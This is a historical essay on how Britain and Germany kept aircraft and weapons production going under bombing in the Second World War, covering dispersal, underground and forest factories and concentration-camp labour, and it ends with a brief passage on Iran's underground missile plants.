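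The factory built 10 Spitfires in June, 23 in July, 37 in August and 56 in September, according to *where were the Spitfires when needed in 1940*, a thread on an aviation forum. A forum is a weak source, but these figures match the quarterly average that Ritchie took from ministry records. Ritchie adds that Nuffield's managers may have solved many of the early problems before Vickers arrived, so the improvement may not all be due to Beaverbrook's intervention. Either way, the duplicate factory became useful only a few weeks before it was needed, and a raid that stopped work in Southampton in June would have left Britain with almost no new Spitfires.

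### The raids on Southampton

Supermarine had two works beside the River Itchen in Southampton, one at Woolston and the other nearby. German bombers hit both on 24 and 26 September 1940, after several raids on the city and its docks. According to Historic England (2021), 55 people died across the city on the second day and 92 were injured, many of them aircraft workers. Hall, in *Chattis Hill*, counts 37 Supermarine workers killed at the two plants.

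Beaverbrook visited and ordered the company to abandon both works. But Ritchie found that the direct damage was limited to the buildings and the aircraft under construction, so most of the jigs and machine tools must have survived. Castle Bromwich was already making the same fighter, so it must have had its own drawings and jigs. Spitfire Makers' *Spitfire Production Sites* records that the company had also begun to requisition other premises before the raids and sometimes needed the ministry's backing to get them.

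Production moved into garages, laundries, warehouses and bus stations, each of which made or stored particular parts before final assembly in Supermarine's hangars. Great British Life's *Southampton's secret war factories* puts the eventual total at more than 60 sites with 1.4 million square feet of floor space. The sites clustered around Southampton, Winchester, Salisbury, Trowbridge, Newbury and Reading. Some of the staff worked at Hursley Park, a country house near Winchester.

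The workforce was harder to move. It fell by far more than the deaths can explain, from 3,660 to 3,079 in the months after the raid. Many of those who remained were salvaging material from the ruins, and the company had great difficulty transferring skilled men to the new sites. The table gives Ritchie's figures for average monthly Spitfire deliveries in 1940, except that it uses 3.3 for Castle Bromwich in the second quarter. Ritchie's figure of 33 is almost certainly a misprint, since the factory had only just started.

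| Quarter of 1940 | Southampton | Castle Bromwich | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | 77 | about 3 | about 80 |
| July–September | 121 | 39 | 160 |
| October–December | 59 | 76 | 135 |

Supermarine's output halved, but total Spitfire output fell by only about a sixth. Castle Bromwich would probably have expanded without the raids, so Britain still lost the aircraft that Southampton would have built. Ritchie says the attack and its consequences almost halved Supermarine's output from September until March 1941, when the company's manager wrote that production was "just recovering from the dispersal". Six months at half the summer rate would mean a loss of around 360 Spitfires.

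This is probably too high, because the summer rate could not have lasted. During the Battle of Britain that summer and autumn, factories used up stocks of materials, worked very long hours and put off making spare parts. The Air Ministry had told the industry in December 1939 to devote 15 to 20 per cent of its output to spares, but during the battle they fell to less than 6 per cent of the output of complete aircraft. Production at Southampton would have slowed somewhat in the autumn even without the bombing.

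Hall says deliveries slowed for only about three weeks and aircraft in storage prevented any real harm. That may be true of deliveries to squadrons, but it can't be true of production. The RAF's repair organisation also supplied nearly 40 per cent of the Spitfires and Hurricanes the RAF received in August and September. Supermarine could therefore take six months to recover without leaving the squadrons short of fighters.

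### Coventry

On the night of 14 November 1940 German bombers attacked Coventry, a city of about 238,000 people where many firms made cars, engines and machine tools. They destroyed or severely damaged about a third of its factories, including the main Daimler works, which was destroyed, and badly damaged another third. The bombs also broke the gas and water mains and cut off electricity and telephones, so even an undamaged factory might be unable to run its machines. Duplicate factories in the same city were little help against the loss of these services because they relied on the same supplies.

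Even so, many of the damaged factories were back in full production within a few months. Some of the most important work had already moved to shadow factories on the outskirts, away from the worst of the fire. National engine output also seems to have been interrupted only briefly. By Ritchie's count, British factories delivered 7,162 aircraft engines in the third quarter of 1940, 6,328 in the fourth and 7,271 in the first quarter of 1941. Their total horsepower fell by less than 4 per cent at the end of 1940 and then rose well above its earlier level.

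The two shadow engine groups were more exposed, since nearly all their factories were in Coventry or Birmingham. According to Hornby's figures, they delivered an average of 593 engines a month in the second quarter of 1940 and 992 a year later. The second group was still starting up in 1940, so we can't tell from this rise how much output was lost to the raids. But the bombing clearly did not stop the groups from growing, even though the ministry had put them in about the least safe place it could have chosen.

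### Scattering the rest of the industry

During the Battle of Britain, Beaverbrook's ministry set out to disperse all aircraft factories, including those not yet bombed, and by the end of October it had requisitioned more than 300 premises. Many large factories had moved part of their work to 20 or 30 places by the end of the year. The makers of the Hurricane in Gloucestershire, a fairly quiet county, used 48. After heavy raids on its Birmingham factory, Birmingham Small Arms, which made the Browning machine gun for aircraft, spread production over more than twelve buildings in three counties.

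Output fell sharply while this was happening. *From Dunkirk to Pearl Harbor*, a chapter of M. M. Postan's official history of British war production, gives a monthly index of aircraft production, adjusted for the size of each aircraft and the labour it required. With January 1942 as 1,000, the index fell from 731 in August 1940 to 581 in September and 527 in January 1941, then rose to 748 in February.

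Hornby attributes the fall in aircraft production in the last three months of 1940 to bomb damage, dispersal and time lost in air-raid warnings. Exhausted stocks and shorter working hours after the summer must also have contributed. Nobody has separated these causes, but the speed of the recovery suggests that most of the industry had lost working time rather than machines. Some production was therefore lost by moving plants that the Germans might never have hit.

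Hornby puts the cost of dispersal at more than £11 million for buildings and £9 million for plant. Ritchie's total of £11 million seems to leave out the plant. Hornby's combined figure of more than £20 million is only about 5 per cent of what the government had committed to aircraft factories and equipment by 1945. Dispersal also added about four million square feet of floor space within a year, even after subtracting what the bombs destroyed. But scattered plants needed more people to run them. At Vickers's Weybridge works, the total workforce grew by 67 per cent between 1940 and 1943, while the number of workers directly engaged in production grew by only 35 per cent.

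### Why Britain could afford it

The German attack was light compared with the later Allied bombing of Germany. About 2,300 bombs, with about 470 tonnes of high explosive, fell on Southampton over the whole war, while Allied bombers dropped more than 18,000 tons on the Leuna oil plant alone. German crews bombing at night usually had to aim at a city rather than a particular factory. The heavy raids also stopped in 1941, as Germany turned to the invasion of the Soviet Union, so British firms could stay in their new premises.

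Scattered production also depends on transport, and German bombing never came close to paralysing Britain's railways and roads. Supplies also kept arriving from abroad. British Guiana, in South America, mined 12,000 tons of bauxite in 1939 and 68,000 tons in 1941, much of it for Canadian smelters that supplied Britain with aluminium. The United States sent machine tools and complete aircraft. A Spitfire workshop in a Salisbury garage could therefore still get its metal, whereas the Soviet factories that moved east in 1941 had lost many of their suppliers.

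Britain had also begun to spread out aircraft production before attacks forced it to. From 1938 the Air Ministry urged airframe firms to give 35 per cent of their work to subcontractors, mainly because it expected a shortage of labour. By July 1939 more than 1,200 firms were making airframe parts, but they accounted for only 15 per cent of the labour. Aircraft firms were therefore used to assembling parts made elsewhere. Several large factories, approved before the war, also began production just as the older plants were dispersing. These new factories did at least as much as dispersal to restore output in 1941.

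Ritchie judges that dispersal made the industry "virtually immune to air attack". This may be right, but the Germans hardly tested it after the spring of 1941, when many of the moves were only a few months old. Later that year Churchill ruled out further voluntary dispersal. Firms gave up their least economical sites and moved back into some of the repaired factories, a choice that German managers did not have in 1944.

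## Splitting large plants: German aircraft production in 1944

German aircraft firms already had some protection from bombing when the war began. When the Air Ministry paid for new plants in the 1930s, it limited most buildings to about 75,000 square feet, roughly the size of a football pitch. A typical plant had several such buildings spread over 30 or 40 acres of open country, so a bomb that hit one would leave the others working. Gilbert adds that firms usually made each part or subassembly in two places. Karl Frydag, who chaired the industry's main committee for aircraft during the war, estimated that plants of this kind were 20 to 25 per cent less efficient than one large building.

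The Ministry also had several companies build each important type. Focke-Wulf designed the FW 190 fighter, but Arado, Fieseler and AGO built it too. Their jigs matched the same masters, so one company could supply wings to another that had lost its wing shop.

### Spare machines and missing workers

The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that the industry had at least 100 per cent excess capacity before the main Allied bombing campaign began in 1943, because most plants normally worked a single shift, which it blamed on small orders. Field Marshal Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft procurement from late 1941, told the investigators that in 1942 he had said to Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, and Hans Jeschonnek, its chief of staff, that even 3,600 fighters a month would be too few against Britain and America. According to Milch, Jeschonnek replied that he would not know what to do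 with more than 360. Jeschonnek had died by the time Milch told this story and could not confirm it, but orders were certainly small. Factories made an average of 323 single-engine fighters a month in the first half of 1942.

Budraß and colleagues agree that the firms had built more plant than they could use by the late 1930s, but they attribute the lack of second shifts mainly to a shortage of workers, whom the army kept drafting. They also found that a single shift could be long. The Survey describes a 40-hour week around the start of the war, but employees at Junkers, the largest firm, were already averaging 53 hours in 1938/39 and 58 two years later.

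The difference matters for a country that hopes to survive bombing, because if orders were the only limit, a government could double output by ordering more. But idle machines also need workers. Germany found many of the extra workers in 1943 and 1944 by bringing in foreigners and prisoners. Some of the spare plant was never much use. The Ostmark engine works in Vienna covered about three million square feet but had made only about 3,000 engines by the end of the war, largely because of problems with the engine's design.

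The same historians also dispute the "armaments miracle", the steep rise in arms output that Albert Speer's ministry advertised after he took office in February 1942. In the firms they studied, output per worker grew by 17.3 per cent in both 1938 and 1939, but by less than 4 per cent a year in 1942 and 1943. Most of the gain came from practice. Three firms needed an average of 100,000 hours to build a Ju 88 bomber in October 1939 and 15,317 in August 1941, and by 1943 Junkers needed about 7,000. Many workers stayed only a few months, so Budraß and colleagues think managers did most of the learning, by improving assembly lines and dividing the work more finely.

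Managers had a reason to do this because the Air Ministry had switched to fixed prices in 1937, and a firm that cut its costs could keep some of the savings. Contracts that repaid a firm's costs plus a percentage would have rewarded waste, but the audits show them only for prototypes and repairs. Although the Survey says aircraft makers mostly worked on such contracts, the audits are better evidence on this than postwar interviews with officials. *Fixed-price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (2010), by the same three historians, names outsourcing as the other main source of productivity growth.

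This is a strong case against crediting Speer with the growth in 1942 and 1943. It is weaker for 1944, because the audited firms mostly built bombers and the data largely stop in 1943.

### Why dispersal waited until 1944

The Air Ministry completed a plan to disperse the whole aircraft industry in 1942. The high command disliked the plan because it was defensive, and the manufacturers thought it would be inefficient and costly. That April, after a British raid, the Ministry ordered firms to move their stores of materials to neighbouring towns, but the factories stayed where they were.

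The manufacturers' objection to dispersal was reasonable in 1942. British aircraft output had dropped while firms were dispersing, and a German firm that moved then would have lost production to escape raids that were still a year away. By the autumn of 1943 the objection was much weaker. After American bombers hit the ball-bearing works at Schweinfurt in October, Göring demanded to know why the industry had not dispersed. According to Gilbert, he calmed down when someone reminded him of his promise that the air force would keep bombers away from Germany. The Ministry then ordered at least two sources for every accessory, but it still did not order a general dispersal.

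German firms had their best chance to move in the next two months. The Americans had lost 60 bombers on one day that summer and 60 on another that autumn, and they stopped flying beyond the range of their escort fighters. They dropped only about 700 tons of bombs on the aircraft industry in November and December, compared with more than 5,200 tons in February. In December Hitler cut the planned peak for single-engine fighters from 4,150 a month to 2,933 to free materials for a heavy bomber.

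"Big Week", from 20 to 25 February 1944, ended the delay. American bombers, now with fighter escort, made 26 attacks on aircraft and engine plants. Karl Otto Saur, a senior official in Speer's ministry, estimated that by 1 March bombing had damaged three-quarters of the factories that made airframes. Damage reached 75 per cent for buildings but only 30 per cent for machines and tools, so the factories still had most of the equipment they needed to start again elsewhere. The general order to disperse came that month.

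The air force also lost many of the pilots who would have flown the new fighters in the week's fighting. Adam Tooze's history of the Nazi economy, *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), reports that Germany lost a third of its fighters and a fifth of their crews in February. By the end of May, the number of pilots killed or disabled equalled the entire fighter force.

### The Jägerstab

Milch's allocations of raw materials had been shrinking that winter because Speer's ministry gave priority to the army. At the end of February he agreed to share control of aircraft production with Speer in return for the ministry's help. The result was an emergency body called the Jägerstab, or Fighter Staff. It had first claim on materials, labour and transport, and Hitler's authority to do whatever would raise fighter output.

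Speer was its nominal head but was ill until May. The Survey says Saur replaced Milch as its working chief within days, while Tooze thinks Milch stayed effectively in control until the summer. Saur certainly had more influence with Hitler. He had just overseen a large increase in tank production, and had kept the aircraft firms short of steel forgings while doing so.

Milch and Saur toured the aircraft factories in a special train, code-named Hubertus, and immediately punished any manager they thought had failed. At Regensburg they court-martialled two building contractors, whom they accused of delaying repairs to the Messerschmitt plant by demanding decent housing for their workers. In March Milch told a meeting of air force engineers to "knock down everybody who blocks your way" and promised to protect them if they broke the law.

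The Jägerstab raised the working week from 50–60 hours to 72, and plants ran seven days a week from March to September. Employees who worked the full 72 hours got a pound and a half of meat a week, three times as much as before, as well as cognac, cigarettes and chocolate. Tooze adds that these rewards went mostly to Germans and the most productive foreigners, while the others faced harsher discipline. Many plants also added a second shift, which made up for much of the capacity they had lost to bombing.

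Couriers rushed scarce parts between factories, and teams stood by in Berlin to go to any plant that had just been bombed. Officials could take spare parts from air force depots to finish new aircraft. The Ruhr steelmakers were so afraid of Saur that they soon ended the shortage of forgings.

Cancelling rare aircraft models could not have freed much capacity, because three basic types, the Me 109, the FW 190 and the Ju 88 with its later versions, made up 74 per cent of the aircraft built in 1944. Saur also claimed to have cut the number of models from 45 in February to nine by September, but the production records do not support this. Meanwhile, the number of Me 109 variants rose from five to ten, and of FW 190 variants from four to eight. Giving up most bombers probably helped more. In August Frydag ordered the transfer of 20,000 workers from bomber plants to fighter plants, but fighter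 output had already risen steeply by then.

### Moving a fighter plant

A company that had to disperse a plant first looked for premises, using the Air Ministry's 1942 plan as a guide. Textile mills and tram sheds were typical choices. The Jägerstab's priority made space fairly easy to get, but many of these buildings had wooden floors or roofs that burned easily.

Before a company moved anything, the old plant ran extra shifts to build up a stock of parts and subassemblies. Final assembly could draw on this stock while the jigs were in transit. If the company had spare jigs or machines, it set them up at the new site first and kept the old line running in the meantime.

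The jigs were easy to move because their frames were heavy steel members bolted together and were not permanently fixed to the floor. Workers could also unbolt and replace a section that a bomb had bent. At the new site, staff had to check the jigs against a master before production could start.

When work moved to a new site, the Ministry or the industry's main committee ordered the workers, both German and foreign, to move with it. The company ran each site as its own branch instead of hiring a subcontractor. This kept experienced people on the same work. Equipping and fully staffing a branch was still hard, especially because toolmakers were scarce and many plants needed them at once. Kurt Tank, who ran Focke-Wulf, said in February 1944 that his company had already spent three million hours of work on jigs and other tools because of the air attacks.

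Focke-Wulf's tail assemblies show how the arrangement worked when a company had no time to prepare. The company made all of its own FW 190 tails at Posen, and in May 1944 American bombers knocked out that plant. Posen had not been able to build up a stock of tails, so the committee that coordinated production of the fighter sent Focke-Wulf identical ones from the reserves of Arado and Fieseler. Assembly continued while Focke-Wulf set up Posen's work again at several smaller sites.

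Saur said he had planned to split the 27 main aircraft plants among 729 small ones. That is exactly 27 sites per plant, so the figure looks more like a rule of thumb than a count of real buildings. About 300 sites were in use at the end of the war. Gilbert gives 329 for March and April 1944 alone, so most of the moves probably happened in those two months. Some branches were a few miles from the parent plant, and others several hundred.

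Between April and August, engine makers split 51 plants, some of which had been created by earlier moves, among 249 locations. Companies aimed to have more than one source for every part and even for final assembly. After the dispersal, Allied intelligence no longer knew where many of the sites were. A factory at Frankenburg, 40 miles from Kassel, made FW 190 wings throughout the bombing and was never hit.

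### Fighter output month by month

Output of single-engine fighters, nearly all of them Me 109s and FW 190s, fell in February 1944 and then rose quickly. In the table, the figures for late 1943, January and July 1944 and January 1945 come from the Survey, and the September figure from Tooze. The other three are estimates. Gilbert says output rose by 30 per cent in March and had trebled by September, which would put February a little under 1,000. The Survey's average of 1,581 a month for the first half of the year then leaves about 2,000 a month for April to June.

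| Period | Single-engine fighters per month |
|---|---|
| Second half of 1943 | 851 |
| January 1944 | 1,315 |
| February | just under 1,000 (estimate) |
| March | about 1,250 (estimate) |
| April–June | about 2,000 (estimate) |
| July | 2,627 |
| September | almost 2,900 |
| January 1945 | 2,509 |

The raids reduced output in February, so growth measured from that month looks larger. September's output was three times February's but only a little over twice January's. Even so, the industry doubled its fighter output in eight months while heavy bombers were attacking it and it was moving its plants, which is remarkable.

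### Where the extra fighters came from

The switch to small aircraft explains little of this rise. Between February and July 1944, total aircraft output rose by 109 per cent in number and by 98 per cent in airframe weight, so the factories were making about twice as much by either measure. The switch matters a great deal over several years, since fighters grew from 18 per cent of the weight of aircraft produced in December 1942 to 72 per cent two years later.

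Measuring output by weight also understates the work needed to build a small aircraft. American agencies had found that the cost of an airframe rises roughly with its weight to the power of two-thirds. A Ju 88 airframe weighed about 4.6 times as much as an Me 109's, so by this rule it would have cost about 2.8 times as much. A factory that gave up one Ju 88 could therefore expect to build fewer than three Me 109s with the same effort.

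Repaired aircraft are harder to allow for. Budraß and colleagues point out that Speer's index of arms production counted old aircraft that had needed only minor repairs, and that it started from two unusually weak months in early 1942, which is good reason to distrust it. But they do not say how many repaired fighters the index included, and the Survey took its monthly figures from Air Ministry records of each manufacturer's output instead. Repairs may have inflated those records too, but only a very large number of them could have produced a doubling. Saur also held back spare parts so that he could report more complete aircraft, which would have left the squadrons with more damaged fighters they could not fix.

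Plans made in 1943 account for a large part of the rise. A fighter took about six months to go from raw material to finished aircraft, so the metal for most of those delivered by July must have been ordered before the Jägerstab had done much. In August 1943 the Air Ministry planned to build 2,822 single-engine fighters in July 1944, and in October it raised the figure to 3,327. In July, at the height of the Jägerstab's success, the factories built 2,627, fewer than either plan.

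Firms had already ordered materials and started making parts for the 1943 programmes, so these were more than plans on paper. Later German programmes set impossible targets. The Ministry said it had also obtained 560,000 more workers for the industry, and it had expanded engine production. Daimler-Benz's main engine plant, at Genshagen near Berlin, delivered 599 engines in January 1943 and 1,002 in February 1944. The raids of late 1943 had mostly hit final assembly, so unfinished parts had piled up at earlier stages of production.

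Tooze draws partly on a report the Air Ministry wrote in the summer of 1944, when it was losing its independence and wanted credit for the boom. The Ministry complained that in the autumn of 1943 Saur's experts had called its targets unachievable, then adopted an almost identical programme once they were in charge. The complaint was self-interested, but the Survey reached much the same view of the 1943 programmes from production records.

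The Jägerstab still made a difference. Milch had turned to Speer because the Air Ministry could not get enough materials for its own programme, so the plans might well have stalled without help. In June 1944 Speer told journalists that he had been moving capacity from the tank industry into aircraft since February, and that this explained the quick recovery. Saur's staff also got the backlog of parts through final assembly, which could raise deliveries within weeks, but only once. The Survey suspects that the Jägerstab achieved its March and April results partly by moving workers from the early stages of production to finishing aircraft, which would have left fewer parts for later. New materials then kept output rising through the summer.

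There is little sign that Saur made the industry more efficient. In July 1944 each worker produced about 1.4 pounds of airframe a day, slightly less than the 1.5 pounds of the previous summer, although the working week was at least 12 hours longer. The comparison is a little unfair to the Jägerstab, because small fighters take more work per pound and the plants were moving at the time. But it suggests that the extra fighters came from more people, longer hours and more materials, and that better methods contributed little.

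## Putting factories underground, in forests and in bunkers

Dispersal made German aircraft plants hard to find, but most of the new premises were ordinary buildings that a bomb could wreck. From 1943 the government also moved production into mines and tunnels, which bombs could not reach, and later into woods, where aircrews could not see it. In the last year of the war, the government started building factories under thick concrete domes. A few of these sites produced a great deal, but many were unfinished when Germany surrendered.

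### What a factory needs underground

When the government issued the general order to disperse in February 1944, it also set up an agency to find underground space. The agency surveyed mine galleries, railway tunnels, salt mines and old fortifications, and the state paid for the conversions. Manufacturers had never wanted such sites, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, but they were now losing so much working time to air-raid alerts that moving underground seemed tolerable.

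Mines are poorly shaped for factories. People and materials enter a deep mine through a shaft, so the capacity of the lift limits how many people and how much material can move in a day. Büssing, which built Daimler-Benz engines under licence, moved part of its work into a salt mine and had to dismantle its larger machines to get them down the shaft. A horizontal tunnel needs no lift, but its roof may fall in if miners make it wide, so most tunnels offered only narrow working spaces.

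Underground factories also needed dry air. Humidity in Büssing's mine rose so high that the precision machine tools corroded. Junkers did much better in another salt mine, at Tarthun near Magdeburg, where 2,400 people built aircraft sections and some complete aircraft. The ventilation was good and the pure salt walls absorbed moisture, so the managers had no complaints about the working space. But the plant was 1,600 feet down, and the small lift had to carry workers up and down almost continuously.

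*Chapter Two Porta Westfalica* (2016), part of a dissertation on a group of tunnels beside the river Weser, describes one ventilation system. A fan drew in outside air and blew it through a water spray, which removed dust and cooled the air in summer. The air then passed over a heater and through ducts to four floors built inside an old sandstone quarry. The system was meant to change all the air eight times an hour and keep the humidity at about 60 per cent. A gutter along the ground-floor wall drained off seeping water. Even so, one firm there crammed 14 welding booths into a space of 36 feet by 22, where the air must have been very bad.

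A concrete wall four feet thick closed the mouth of the quarry, but the electrical switch room was outside, as were the boilers on the hillside, and the water came from the town's supply. Bombs could therefore have stopped work without getting through the wall.

### The Goldfisch mine

In the spring of 1944 Daimler-Benz received orders to move much of the machining at its Genshagen works to a gypsum mine above the river Neckar, near Heidelberg, under the code name Goldfisch (Goldfish). The plan was for 7,000 workers to use 2,500 machine tools to make crankshafts, cylinder heads and connecting rods in about 500,000 square feet of the mine. Genshagen, roughly 300 miles away, would still assemble the engines.

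The mine's entrance was about 100 feet up a hillside, and only a primitive road led to it. Builders had to level the floor and install ventilation, electricity and sanitation. They laid a railway spur halfway up the hill and built a lift from there to the mine, but it was not ready until the beginning of 1945. The original entrance was too small for the flow of people and goods, so they opened a second. They never finished the pumping station on the river, and they never built the planned underground power station, so the plant shared the local community's electricity.

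A committee within the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps, was responsible for preparing the mine. The Survey does not mention that the committee used prisoners. The first 500 prisoners arrived from Dachau in mid-March 1944, according to *flugmotorenwerk goldfisch*, a page on a battlefield history website. The page says that a raid on Genshagen that month prompted the move, and that the machines and about 5,000 workers and technicians followed in early May. The Survey instead dates the raid to July and the move to late summer. The two accounts could be describing different stages, since moving a plant of this size may well have taken months.

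The mine lost power whenever bombs damaged the local power stations. Dampness harmed the machine tools, and managers often left the entrances open to let in unheated air, which made many workers ill. In one tunnel, falling rock killed people and damaged machines. The Survey says precision work was almost impossible.

The mine still supported a sizeable output of engines. The Survey reports that Genshagen recovered to only 70 per cent of its earlier rate after the move. The Survey's monthly figures show a weaker recovery. Output fell from 1,200 engines in July 1944 to 450 in August, and stayed below 60 per cent of the July figure for the rest of the year, never exceeding 700 a month. The two measures may differ because the monthly figures cover several engine models. Other factories made the same engine for the Me 109, so the national supply did not fall seriously.

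Attacks on railways interrupted deliveries to Goldfisch during the winter. On 23 March 1945 heavy bombers attacked a railway bridge near the mine and also damaged the power cables, the main water plant and the access road. Bombs that fell on the hill only dislodged a few rocks inside the mine. That spring, low-flying aircraft attacked local roads and railways until work became impossible.

The Daimler-Benz managers concluded that an underground plant needed its own power, water, forge, foundry and assembly line, as well as underground transport for workers and materials. Without all these, they said, working underground was "a hopeless undertaking". That is probably too strong, since their own mine had kept producing hundreds of engines a month, but they were right that the rock had protected only one stage of production.

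### Mittelwerk

The largest weapons plant in the tunnels made the V-2, a rocket that carried about a ton of explosive up to 210 miles. The German army had developed it at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, and was preparing to produce it there when British bombers attacked in August 1943. Speer then recommended moving production underground, and Hitler agreed at once, according to *Hans Kammler*, an encyclopedia article on the SS officer who oversaw the move.

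The new site was a set of tunnels in the Kohnstein, a hill near Nordhausen in central Germany. A private company had started digging them in 1936, and they had been used to store oil and petrol. A new state company, Mittelwerk, began installing machinery in September 1943.

Two roughly parallel tunnels, each more than a mile long, ran through the hill, with 47 cross tunnels between them. Workers made parts and subassemblies in the cross tunnels and passed them to a main tunnel for final assembly. Railway tracks ran into both main tunnels, so crews could load finished rockets out of sight of aircraft. The plant had about 1.2 million square feet of floor, good lighting, temperature-controlled air and at least 140 feet of rock overhead. Junkers used about half of it to make aircraft engines, including jet engines for the Me 262 fighter. Moving there set Junkers' production back by three months.

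V-2 assembly began in early 1944, and the plant later took on the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that carried a similar load. The table gives V-2 output from the records of Speer's ministry, and estimates by Georg Rickhey, Mittelwerk's director. The V-2 totals include a few hundred rockets from Peenemünde.

| Period | V-2s, ministry records | V-2s, Rickhey | V-1s at Mittelwerk, Rickhey |
|---|---|---|---|
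| To August 1944 | 1,626 | 1,855 | 600 |
| September | 601 | 515 | 750 |
| October | 650 | 665 | 800 |
| November | 650 | 765 | 1,400 |
| December | 618 | 865 | 1,500 |
| January 1945 | 700 | 750 | 1,600 |
| February | 616 | 800 | 1,750 |
| March | 490 | 700 | 2,200 |
| Total | 5,951 | 6,915 | 10,600 |

The ministry's V-2 figures are more reliable for the last three months, because Rickhey's figures for that period are probably planned output. Production was low in mid-1944 for reasons unrelated to the tunnels. About 80 per cent of the rockets were bursting in the air, so in June Hitler cut the order to 156 a month until engineers solved the problem. Later, shortages of sheet metal, alcohol and liquid oxygen limited the programme.

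The tunnels' advantage is less obvious for the V-1. The above-ground Volkswagen plant at Fallersleben made about 21,450 V-1s, twice as many as Mittelwerk. American bombers attacked it four times between April and August 1944, but its reinforced concrete structure held and assembly continued on the ground floor. Volkswagen replaced the damaged presses with similar ones at another of its plants.

The Allies never attacked Mittelwerk directly. The Survey thought no raid would have had more than a temporary effect, even though the railway lines, tunnel entrances and transformers were exposed. It also acknowledged that destroying the power stations that served the plant, about ten miles away, would have stopped production for a while. The V-2's pump and turbine came only from a factory at Jenbach, in Austria, and Allied intelligence missed its importance. Mittelwerk's record shows that a well-equipped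 tunnel plant could produce for more than a year, but not that it could have done so under a determined attack on its surroundings. Production finally collapsed in early April 1945, when the transport system failed.

### The prisoners who built the tunnels

Hitler and Speer gave the SS the job of moving V-2 production because it could supply prisoners. Hans Kammler, the head of SS construction, had inmates from the Buchenwald concentration camp working at the site by the end of August 1943. The V-2 specialists were also responsible, and *Engineering Consent* (Petersen, 2005) traces the results of their decision to use camp labour.

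The camp beside the tunnels became known as Mittelbau-Dora. The Survey counted about 6,000 prisoners and 3,100 Germans making V-weapons, who worked an average of 70 hours a week. It called living conditions in the camp intolerable. So many prisoners died that managers constantly had to replace workers and struggled to maintain quality. Some prisoners sabotaged the rockets by letting dust into the delicate controls.

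Historians generally estimate that about 60,000 people passed through Mittelbau-Dora and its subcamps and about 20,000 of them died. In the first winter, the SS made prisoners sleep in the tunnels while others were still blasting rock nearby. More prisoners died doing construction work than assembling rockets. The Survey says the tunnels needed only minor changes, which is hard to believe given how many prisoners the work killed. *Whatever it takes*, an exhibition text from the memorial site Gedenkstätte Porta, says that prisoners did most of the construction and conversion.

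Making the V-2 probably killed more people than firing it did, even though many of the prisoners who died at Mittelbau-Dora were working on other projects. The rocket killed about 2,700 people in the London area and others elsewhere.

In 1944 Kammler also took charge of moving factories underground for the Jägerstab, and was soon managing at least 25 projects at once. *Hans Kammler, Hitler’s Last Hope, in American Hands* (Döbert and Karlsch, 2019) describes the extent of his powers over the production and use of the newest weapons by the end of the war.

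The SS destroyed its records at Porta Westfalica, so the history of the camps there depends largely on survivors' accounts. *Introduction Extermination Through Labor*, from the same dissertation, argues that the SS there cared mainly about completing the projects and little about what happened to the workers. This is different from a deliberate policy of working people to death, but hundreds of prisoners still died.

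By late 1944 the German high command had decided that production must return to a few large sites, this time in buildings that could withstand the heaviest known bombs. The design came from the concrete shelters that protected German submarines in port. Each factory was to be a dome about 80 feet high, with three or four storeys inside and concrete 20 to 30 feet thick. Builders started two in Bavaria, at Kaufering and Mühldorf, with about a million square feet each, and three more were planned. Subcamps of Dachau supplied much of the labour for both. Most of the prisoners there were Jewish, and thousands of them died from hunger, disease and exhausting work such as carrying cement. Steel and cement ran short in the last months, and both factories were about half complete when the war ended.

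### Factories in the woods

After trying ordinary dispersal and underground plants, Messerschmitt decided that small wooden factories hidden in forests were the quickest way to escape the bombers. It built more than a dozen, mostly for the Me 262. One at Horgau, about seven miles west of Augsburg, made wings, noses and tails. Its 21 buildings, seven of them barracks, had about 25,000 square feet of floor space in total. The factory employed 845 people in two shifts. Treetops met above the roofs, which the builders painted green. Another plant nearby assembled the aircraft, and pilots used the motorway as a runway for test flights.

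At the Survey's request, company officials compared a forest factory at Gauting, near Munich, with an underground plant at Kematen, in Austria.

| | Gauting (forest) | Kematen (underground) |
|---|---|---|
| Productive floor space, planned | 60,000 sq ft | 45,000 sq ft |
| Productive floor space, actual | 60,000 sq ft | 27,000 sq ft |
| Construction time, planned | 2 months | 8 months |
| Construction time, actual | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
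| Cost | RM 700,000 | RM 4,076,000 |
| Production workers | 1,200 | 729 |
| Time lost to raids | 50 hours a month | None |

Each usable square foot at Kematen cost about 13 times as much as at Gauting. If the builders had finished Kematen at no further cost, each square foot would still have cost nearly eight times as much. The 50 hours lost to air raids at Gauting were about a sixth of a month's work for an employee on a 72-hour week. That is significant, but much less than the loss from waiting an extra eight months for a factory.

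The comparison covers only one pair of plants, and Messerschmitt already preferred forests. A wooden shed had no protection if the enemy found it. The Allies never located any of the forest factories, although they noticed that the Germans were using the motorway as a runway, and Allied fighters destroyed many Me 262s half hidden beside it. But the factories operated only in the last months of the war, so the Allies had little time to look for them. The sheds suited light work such as joining aircraft sections, but they could not have held a steelworks or an oil refinery.

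### Sites that came too late

Mittelwerk was in production within about six months because the tunnels already existed and the V-2 had very high priority. Goldfisch, Tarthun and the forest plants also produced useful quantities of parts, as did Henschel, which made sections of the Ju 88 bomber in an unfinished underground railway tunnel on the edge of Berlin.

Other projects used up labour and machines but produced very little. Messerschmitt's complex at Kahla, near Weimar, was meant to build 1,000 Me 262s a month by the end of 1945. Workers had installed all the tools and production was due to begin in March, but it had hardly started when the war ended. The engine maker BMW spent the summer of 1944 moving machines from Munich to a railway tunnel at Markirch in Alsace. It finished in September, just as the Allied armies approached, and had to take everything back. BMW lost several thousand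 engines through dispersal, more than it had lost through earlier bombing.

At Porta Westfalica, a maker of aircraft parts had almost finished installing its machines when planners gave its tunnel to an oil refinery, because Allied bombers had begun attacking fuel plants and a refinery could not easily be split among small sites. The refinery was about 85 per cent complete when the war ended. In a neighbouring quarry, some 1,200 to 1,400 workers, most of them young Jewish women from concentration camps, made radio valves on machinery from the Philips works in the Netherlands. The plan was to make 12,000 valves a day, but according to *Chapter Two Porta Westfalica*, they made only about 7,000 working valves in total because of dust and sabotage.

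### Iran's underground missile plants

Iran makes some of its missiles underground. Israel attacked its missile programme in June 2025, and the United States and Israel bombed it for months in 2026. Details of the damage are incomplete, and each side has reasons to mislead. The Pentagon said it had destroyed up to 90 per cent of Iran's industrial base for missiles, drones and naval weapons. In August, Kayhan, a newspaper that the Supreme Leader's office controls, published an unusually detailed description of underground missile plants. The Levant Files' *Iran Unveils Underground Missile Plants as Kayhan Frames Show of Strength* (2026) treats the description as a political message.

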